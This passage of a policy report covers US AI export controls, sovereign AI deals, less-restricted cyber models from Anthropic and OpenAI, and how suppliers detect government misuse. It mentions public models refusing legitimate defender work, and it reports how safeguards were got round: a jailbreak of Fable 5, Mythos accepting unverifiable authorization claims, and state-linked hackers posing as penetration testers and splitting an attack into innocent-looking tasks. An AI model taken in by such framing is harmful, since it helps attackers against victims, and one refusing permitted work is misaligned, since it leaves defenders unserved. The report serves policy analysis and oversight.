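The notice requires much less information about what a government will do with its purchase. One of a proposal's eight required parts covers end uses and end users that might raise questions under export controls or other national security rules. Officials then consider four factors: compliance with the program's requirements, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. None of the required parts or selection factors mentions human rights, domestic surveillance or what a model should refuse to do. Companies must describe their privacy and security measures, but the stated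 purpose of these measures is to secure the software and AI systems.

Such questions might make more sense later, because a consortium doesn't need a buyer when it applies. The executive order also requires proposals to comply with American "end user policies", according to an October 2025 notice in the Federal Register, and officials could read that phrase to include a buyer's treatment of its citizens. If a sale needs an export license, they can raise the subject during the license review. But designated packages get priority in those reviews, and officials may never review a sale that needs no license.

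On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, having received 78 applications. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, the business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own or other companies' models, hosted on American cloud infrastructure. US commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". Sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but they still have to win the contracts themselves.

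A second route opened on November 30 for companies with a particular foreign deal in mind. They need to supply only the layers that deal requires. This probably suits sovereign AI partnerships better, since few governments buy a whole stack from one group. The U.S. Department of Commerce first described both routes in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). It said the technology could go to "trusted foreign buyers" but did not explain how it would judge trust.

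The government may also start to favor particular suppliers. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration plans to name more than 25 "AI National Champions", possibly including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them compete for customers abroad.

### Which data centers now need a license?

The new chip rule, which took effect on November 19, mainly addresses a gap in the older controls. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were for a company based in China. But Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

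The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, in any country, that gives certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

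A "significant volume" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore around 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. This is low by the standards of new data centers. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a license.

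BIS has tried to block the obvious ways around the rule. Data centers that pool their capacity count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. Exporters must find out who owns or controls a data center's customers, and if the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew a license was necessary. The restriction also applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a license, and operators that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

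The rule partly determines whom G42 may serve. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that G42's place on the list of approved buyers doesn't override the new restriction. G42 would need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, but this rule wouldn't apply if it rented the same amount to the police of an African country outside the embargoed group.

BIS also added a license requirement for chips going to Brazil and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in Southeast Asia, because it sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to prohibited users. About 45 countries now face a license requirement based on destination. Greece, Norway and Chile do not, so the American government's permission is rarely an obstacle for them. The UAE keeps the exemptions it received in July, and BIS will presume that most other buyers there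 should get a license.

In the five added countries, the license requirement doesn't apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. The Malaysian government needs a US license to buy its own AI servers, but Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without one and probably rent the capacity to the same government. Ownership, the most independent form of sovereign AI, is therefore harder to get than a service from an American company.

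The remote-access part of the rule may not survive in its present form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule under existing law. The administration was also divided. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can still revise the rule.

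In the rule, BIS also claims that the 2023 restriction already applied if a Chinese company was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review article objects that BIS is in effect making the ban retroactive, since companies had reason to think such rentals were legal.

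### No general control on model weights

The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and puts nothing similar in its place. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control among the provisions that BIS removed, along with the validated end-user program for data centers. Little changed in practice, because BIS had never enforced the control. But a supplier that wanted to give a friendly government a private copy of a frontier model would no longer face a licensing requirement designed for that case. Other export restrictions could still apply, for example if the recipient were on a blacklist, but otherwise the decision would be largely the supplier's.

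Washington can still intervene in individual cases. Under the new rule, BIS can notify a company that it needs a license to send specified items to particular people or destinations. In June 2026, Anthropic also needed government authorization to let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models. The government lifted its restrictions a few days later, according to Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). The episode suggests that officials can restrict a particular model without a general control on weights, although a foreign government would have trouble predicting when they might.

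None of this can recall a model that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, because a large open-weight model is of limited use to a ministry that can't run it at scale. Washington has given up much of its control over chips in the UAE.

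### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the US State Department brought together in December 2025 to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. The declaration expresses shared intentions and is not a treaty. Members discuss joint projects, investment and the protection of sensitive technology, but signing does not by itself entitle them to a quota of chips.

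The November rule shows that Pax Silica membership gives little protection. Singapore is now on the list of countries that need licenses. The rule also changes which chip designers can have advanced chips made without extra restrictions, and designers based in Israel can't qualify for "authorized" status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers that BIS has not already approved. The UAE and Qatar have done much better, but both also promised large investments, and the UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran, so it is hard to tell whether Pax Silica helped them.

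### What counts in a buyer's favor?

The most important factor in the published documents is the risk that chips or computing power will reach China. It is the stated reason for the licenses that Singapore and Malaysia now need, and it explains the rules on remote access and customer checks in the Qatari deal. It also helps explain why the UAE has better terms than Saudi Arabia, since American officials know the UAE's system for tracking sensitive goods well.

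An alliance helps, but formal ally status isn't enough. BIS added Thailand and Brazil to the license list even though both are Major Non-NATO Allies of the United States. The UAE's more recent military support seems to have counted for more. The role of investment is harder to assess because no document states how much is required. But the Commerce Department cites Qatar's investments and its trade deficit with the United States in the same announcement as the chips, and BIS cited Emirati investment in its July rule, so officials probably give the money some weight.

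American ownership is another advantage. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for data centers run by American companies, BIS wants G42 to become American, and the November rule favors US companies in the five added countries. This preference might protect some people from their own government, because an American operator may be able to see misuse and cut off service. Any such protection would be a side effect, since the documents justify the preference by American economic and security interests. The exemption for Emirati ministries, by contrast, lets a state own the machines.

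Misuse by the buyer's own government can affect Washington's decision, mainly in extreme cases. Washington can blacklist agencies, weigh human rights when reviewing individual licenses, or move a whole country into the arms-embargoed group, as it did with Nicaragua in 2024, partly because of the government's repression. But the November rule's examples of the dangers of advanced AI are weapons, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and do not include a government's persecution of its own citizens.

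As a result, an American official can ask what AI servers are for when a Brazilian police force orders them, because the order now needs a license, but the UAE's interior ministry can order the same servers without that review. BIS didn't intend the Brazilian review as a human rights safeguard, and may well ask only whether the servers could end up in China. Legal 500's article notes that BIS hasn't explained which factors it will consider for data center licenses.

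### Would refusal hand the market to China?

The administration's main argument for exporting AI is that if American companies can't sell to foreign governments, Chinese companies will, and a government that has built its data centers and trained its staff around Chinese technology may not switch back. The call for proposals says the program should reduce international dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and it favors packages for markets where American involvement could decide whether a buyer chooses an American or a Chinese product. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, says that global AI infrastructure should be built on "American technology, standards, and values".

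This argument can also be made about human rights. An American supplier may have usage rules, face a free press at home, and refuse some requests. If the realistic alternative is a Chinese supplier that doesn't ask how its technology will be used, refusing the sale could leave a country's dissidents worse off. But the government's program does little to secure this advantage. The call for proposals names specific American cybersecurity standards that a package can follow, and it names no equivalent standard for values.

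Critics also doubt that China can replace the United States so easily, at least in chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. The proposed UAE deal alone allowed up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Chinese production may have grown since, but in 2025 no Chinese supplier could have filled a Gulf state's order for a very large data center. The administration's argument is stronger for models, because anyone can download capable Chinese ones.

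American policy toward China also weakens the argument. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau. If the administration defends these sales as a way to keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, it is treating access to chips as leverage even over its main rival. It is then fair to ask why it doesn't use that leverage to influence how friendly governments treat their citizens.

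Washington can attach such conditions to a sale instead of refusing it. Qatar has accepted rules on who may enter its data centers or use them remotely, and G42 gave up its Huawei equipment. A ban on using the chips for persecution would be harder to negotiate, since rulers resist limits on their police more than limits on who uses their data centers. It would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but would need access to a ministry's work to find out whether it was ranking dissidents.

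Even an imperfect condition would give officials grounds to withhold the next shipment. They have more opportunity to impose conditions on Qatar, whose chips still need export authorization, than on Emirati ministries that can already order without a license.

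## Do some governments get versions that refuse less?

A government that owns its chips still needs an American supplier's permission to use the best American models, and the supplier decides what those models will refuse. A national version may refuse more than the public product, for example because local law bans a subject. A relaxed-policy version, which the supplier gives only to selected customers, refuses less. It goes further than a written exception in a usage policy, which permits a use without changing how the model responds.

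Extra refusals matter most for censorship, because they limit what a whole population can learn from the model. For hacking and weapons, the danger comes from removing refusals. An agency with a relaxed-policy version can ask directly for working attack code, and a few officials could use it against people who have never used the model. The same version could also have extra refusals, so that it won't discuss a royal family but will help the country's security service break into a journalist's phone. There is no public sign that an American supplier has sold such a version.

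### One model under two names

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. The two forms have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

A program called a probe monitors Fable 5.1's internal calculations and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic says the filters catch hacking tests so consistently that Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests.

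The filters allow some defensive work. Fable 5.1 will search a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, but it will not search a compiled program, the form that runs on a computer. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

Mythos 5.1 is much more useful to an attacker than Claude Opus 5. In one test, Anthropic gave it known crashes in an outdated version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so breaking into an ordinary computer would be harder.

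Even for Mythos, Anthropic relaxes only certain restrictions, and it vets customers separately for biology and for hacking. The model also keeps the refusals it learned in post-training, and it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept a claim of authorization that it couldn't verify. This is a weakness in government use, because an official could claim to have a warrant that the model can't check.

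Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thinks, but is not certain, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Relaxed biology safeguards would therefore help a small group of amateurs more than a state with a weapons program, which already employs trained scientists.

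Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so a government that obtained Fable's weights would also have Mythos's. On a disconnected installation, the two would differ only until officials found a way to switch off the filters. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 also conflicted with the zero data retention that many governments request. The company kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

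### OpenAI's grades of access

OpenAI offers versions of its models that refuse less through Daybreak, its program for approved cyber defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two grades of access. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests in the public version. OpenAI intends it for everyday defense, such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). The intended users of Daybreak Red include researchers and teams that organizations hire to test their systems by attacking them.

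OpenAI measured how often each version complied with advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The public version of Sol complied with 1.5 percent, the Blue version with 2.0 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0 percent. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI needed further post-training to remove those refusals.

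The test measured willingness more than skill. On another test, which required models to find vulnerabilities and report them clearly, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. Red mainly gives customers a model that will do things Sol refuses to do.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the Chrome browser's stored cookies. The Blue version refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A company could use such a tool to test its own laptops, but because cookies can keep people logged in to websites, a police force could also use it to get into an activist's email. OpenAI tries to keep out abusive users by checking customers' identities, monitoring their use, and requiring legal declarations about their work.

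A government can also receive a model's findings without having access to the model. OpenAI lets 16 partner companies, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use Daybreak models on their clients' systems. The clients receive the findings, but only the partners can use the models. The safeguards vary by contract, according to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026).

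OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, more tightly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release in August because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI later released Astra with safeguards and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of selected testers. OpenAI does not appear to have named a foreign government that uses those capabilities in its operations.

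American public bodies have the easiest route to versions that refuse less. OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity for Blue, at half price. These entities can also apply for Red. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given any foreign country's public sector a similar blanket approval.

### Which foreign bodies have access?

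Several foreign public bodies use OpenAI's cyber models. Most of the entries below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The British entry comes from Anthropic's June statement, and the last entry comes from the ADNOC agreement described earlier.

| Body | What it received | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 before its release | Testing the safeguards |
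| NATO Communications and Information Agency | OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models | Protecting allied networks |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | OpenAI's cyber models | Finding flaws in software that EU institutions use |
| National cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models | Cyber defense |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Daybreak | Defending civilian infrastructure |
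| ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company | Daybreak Blue | Cybersecurity help |

The British institute's access was for testing. Anthropic says the institute, the US government, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Britain learned about the model's weaknesses but got no right to use the model to protect ministries or to spy. Testers may still see a less restricted model than any customer does. Anthropic says it gives some outside evaluators versions without the training that makes a model harmless.

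The other bodies use the models in their daily work. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, in a month. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and the developers have published fixes for all of them. ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, using models from OpenAI and others. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed that 95 percent were genuine. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software. MikroTik fixed them, and OpenAI reports that the fixes stopped the attacks the Polish team had observed.

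Ukraine's access began with an offer, announced by OpenAI on September 23, 2026, for Ukrainian teams to use Daybreak to find software vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes. The country's response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, power systems and telecommunications. OpenAI describes the purpose as civilian defense, but a country at war could also use a tool that finds software flaws for military purposes.

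The terms of these arrangements are mostly private. In its account of the work with NATO and the European agencies, OpenAI doesn't say which have Blue and which have Red, what it charges, or how long it keeps records of their requests. ADNOC is the clearest case because its agreement names Blue, though ADNOC is a company, not a security agency.

The program may extend beyond the named bodies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, including defense and law enforcement organizations, but does not identify their countries. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, starting in the United States, and said it intended to expand to partner countries within weeks.

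No foreign government appears to have operational use of an American frontier model without safeguards. The known users have models with fewer filters or trained refusals, and the supplier still monitors their use and sets conditions on it. That could change without an announcement, especially in classified work.

### Washington's say over Mythos

The American government has had much more influence over foreign access to Mythos than OpenAI has reported it having over foreign access to Daybreak. Anthropic first shared a preview of Mythos with a limited group in April 2026. Later that month, the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organizations to 120. An unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

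Access expanded anyway, and by early June roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries were in the program, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. It is unclear how many were foreign government agencies.

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a license to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the order as blocking foreign governments, companies and individuals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

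The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

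American officials were also concerned that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the concern reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company. None of the reported concerns was about what an allied government might do to its own citizens.

On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved company could use the model but the French government could not. Commerce lifted the export controls completely on June 30, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government before restoring access for international partners. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the company limited it to some American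 organizations, according to the technology site tbreak. It is unclear whether any foreign agency has received it since.

The US government also influenced the release of the OpenAI model behind Daybreak Blue. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only for partners the government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI planned wider access within weeks. It doesn't mention American approval of each recipient in its account of the work with NATO and the European agencies, though officials may have approved them privately.

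The June order frustrated European officials, who did not know when they would regain access. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the order risked discouraging foreign governments from building their future on American AI. Losing access is most dangerous for a cyber agency that relies on a relaxed-policy version, because it could happen during an attack and no public version would do the same work.

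### Does defensive access also help attackers?

OpenAI argues that Daybreak is needed because attackers will soon have powerful models too, so defenders have only a short time to find and fix their vulnerabilities. Axios notes that many defenders have complained about public models refusing legitimate work, and a water company can't use a model to fix a flaw that the model won't discuss. The European results support OpenAI's argument. When MikroTik repaired its routers after the Polish report, it also protected customers outside Poland.

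But an agency that finds a vulnerability could also keep it secret and use it to break into other people's systems until someone publishes a fix. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain greater control of a computer. It is working with partners to disclose and fix them. A government with the same model could pass its findings to its spies instead, and in some countries the body that protects official networks is part of an intelligence agency.

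A supplier would have trouble telling these cases apart, because finding the flaw looks the same whether the agency plans to report it or exploit it, and nobody can read 300 billion tokens a month. A request to attack a particular foreign network would be easier to notice, but an agency could use other tools for the attack itself. OpenAI has also supported a NATO-affiliated exercise called Crossed Swords, in which participants built AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that can include attacks. OpenAI says the training emphasized human oversight.

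Giving Blue to allied cyber agencies still seems justified. These agencies have used OpenAI's models to produce fixes that outsiders can check, and the Blue version of Sol refuses nearly all of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. It could help an attacker find a flaw, but it would usually refuse to build the rest of the attack. Red is much harder to justify for a government with a record of hacking its critics, because GPT-5.6-Cyber will do most of what an attacker asks.

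OpenAI could reduce that risk by sending an approved partner to test such a government's systems, so that officials never use the model. It could also require any government with Red to report the flaws it finds to the software's developer within a fixed period. OpenAI could compare some of the findings with the reports that developers receive if the model runs in its cloud and it keeps the records, but it could not do this for a disconnected installation.

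## Have usage limits ever been enforced against a government?

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported what the unit was storing on the company's servers. This is the best-documented case of a supplier enforcing its usage rules against a government. No supplier of a frontier model appears to have publicly cut off a partner government for misuse.

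### Who could act, and what would they need to know?

| Possible enforcer | What it can do | What it would have to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the model | Warn the customer, close accounts, end the contract, withhold new versions | What officials asked the model to do, and why |
| Cloud operator | Disable storage, computing or AI services | What the customer stores and runs |
| BIS | Refuse or revoke licenses, blacklist an agency | Where the chips are, who uses them and for what |
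| The buyer's courts and regulators | Order an agency to stop, compensate victims, punish officials | That the system exists and whom it has harmed |
| Outside auditors | Report to the supplier, a regulator or the public | What the logs and instructions contain, which requires the government's consent |

Providers usually have the most trouble finding out what a system is for. A cloud operator may know that a ministry has rented a lot of storage but not what is in it.

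Courts in the buyer's country have the strongest powers, because they can make officials testify and hand over files, but they are little help where judges answer to the ruler. Even independent judges usually need someone to bring a complaint, and people rarely know that an agency has collected their calls or posts. An auditor could investigate without a complaint, but no published sovereign AI deal appears to let an auditor inspect how a ministry uses its model.

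### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the American National Security Agency. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

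According to these sources, the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area for the unit within Azure. Several sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units had bought Microsoft's cloud services.

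Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 opinion that French and German laws on human rights in companies' supply chains could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. The project went ahead, with much of the data in Europe.

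The case concerns cloud storage more than AI models, although the ministry also used Microsoft's AI services. It is still relevant to sovereign AI deals because Microsoft's terms covered both kinds of service, and its privacy promises limited what it could learn about the ministry's use of either.

### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft and an outside firm had already investigated the company's work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that they had found no evidence that the Defense Ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in clouds that other companies provide.

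The review missed an archive on Microsoft's own servers, which those blind spots don't explain. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* suggests that the review failed partly because the people who knew most were the least forthcoming with the reviewers. Some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, seemed to understand the data's military purpose. Microsoft told the reporters in August that it had never been aware of the surveillance, and called the allegations about its leadership's involvement false.

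Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian for its reporting and wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

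Privacy was only part of the obstacle. The evidence that led Microsoft to act came from its own business records, which it could have read without breaking any promise to the customer. The journalists supplied a precise allegation, so the reviewers knew what to look for. A supplier that has agreed not to read a ministry's data can therefore still learn something by assigning someone to review how much storage the ministry buys, where that storage is and what the supplier's engineers discuss with the ministry.

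### What Microsoft switched off, and what continued

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli Defense Ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the rules. Microsoft later said more directly that some of the use "violated our terms of service", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which services it suspended and which remain active, as Access Now complains in *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*.

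Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, and cloud and AI services, including translation. Microsoft also still helps Israel defend its networks. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, citing Middle East Eye, describes a contract for software licenses that runs until 2027. The published budget documents don't show which military units use the software.

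The cutoff probably did little to interrupt the surveillance. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions about this. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up the data, according to Lawfare. The army had said publicly that Microsoft was not storing or processing any data for it, which seems inconsistent with what Microsoft found.

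In November 2026 the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, drawing on Al Jazeera, relayed reports that the Israeli military was storing photographs of Palestinians on Amazon's cloud. An activist it quoted put the number of photographs at 3.5 million. The photographs are a different collection from the phone calls, but the reports suggest that one supplier's decision doesn't bind another.

### What changed inside Microsoft

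The affair seems to have changed Microsoft more than Unit 8200. The head of Microsoft's Israeli office and several other managers left after headquarters investigated the office's dealings with the Defense Ministry. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, which cites the business daily Globes, headquarters had limited trust in the Israeli team and temporarily put the French office in charge. The Defense Ministry was expected to renew important contracts on a smaller scale and had already moved some of its systems to Amazon and Google.

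Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) describes Microsoft's image in Israel as being at a low point. It attributes this partly to the cutoff, but also notes that Amazon and Google had won the government's main cloud tender. This suggests that a supplier that cuts off a government could lose other public business in the country.

Microsoft closed the review in June 2026 with its findings unchanged, and announced five follow-up steps. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) mentions two of them: stricter checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts, and a review of how it oversees security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. Microsoft also opened an anonymous channel for employees who think a project breaks its policies.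 These steps could help Microsoft find the next case without relying on a newspaper's reporting. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that nobody examined what the military data contained, and that Microsoft's report omits the departures in Israel.

In a proposal to Microsoft's shareholders, IPJC (2026) stresses that the Guardian identified the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights checks did not. Conditions for detection were unusually good because the data was in Microsoft's cloud, the company's engineers had been in daily contact with the unit, some employees were protesting, and investors were asking questions. Reporters would have much more trouble finding 11 sources in a country that imprisons people for leaking. If the unit had kept the recordings on its own disconnected servers, Microsoft would have had nothing to switch off.

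### The misuse that AI companies find themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic catch some state-linked users without being alerted by the press, and both describe examples in public threat reports. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The users wrote in Chinese and were active mainly during Chinese business hours.

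OpenAI's October 2025 report described a case closer to the example of the interior ministry that wanted a ranking of its critics. Users with apparent ties to Chinese government bodies had asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for surveillance systems. One proposed system would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. OpenAI banned the accounts. The requests it described were for planning and paperwork, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had run such a system on its models.

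Anthropic described a more serious case that November. A group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude's programming tool to attack about 30 organizations, including companies and government agencies, and broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing a client's defenses, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, closed accounts as it identified them over about ten days, and notified the affected organizations.

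Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the project behind it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked for help editing a status report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

None of these accounts belonged to a government with a sovereign AI deal, and neither company appears to have reported closing such a government's account. The nearest example may be a set of accounts that OpenAI traced in June 2025 to a marketing company in the Philippines, an American ally. The marketing company had been producing comments that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., but OpenAI did not attribute the accounts to the government.

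Partner governments may misuse these models less, but they would also be harder to catch, because their officials are supposed to be using the service and the contract may prevent the supplier from keeping their conversations. A supplier could also settle a problem with a partner privately, since it has a relationship to protect. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so it had no government contract there to lose by banning those users.

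### What two limits cost Anthropic

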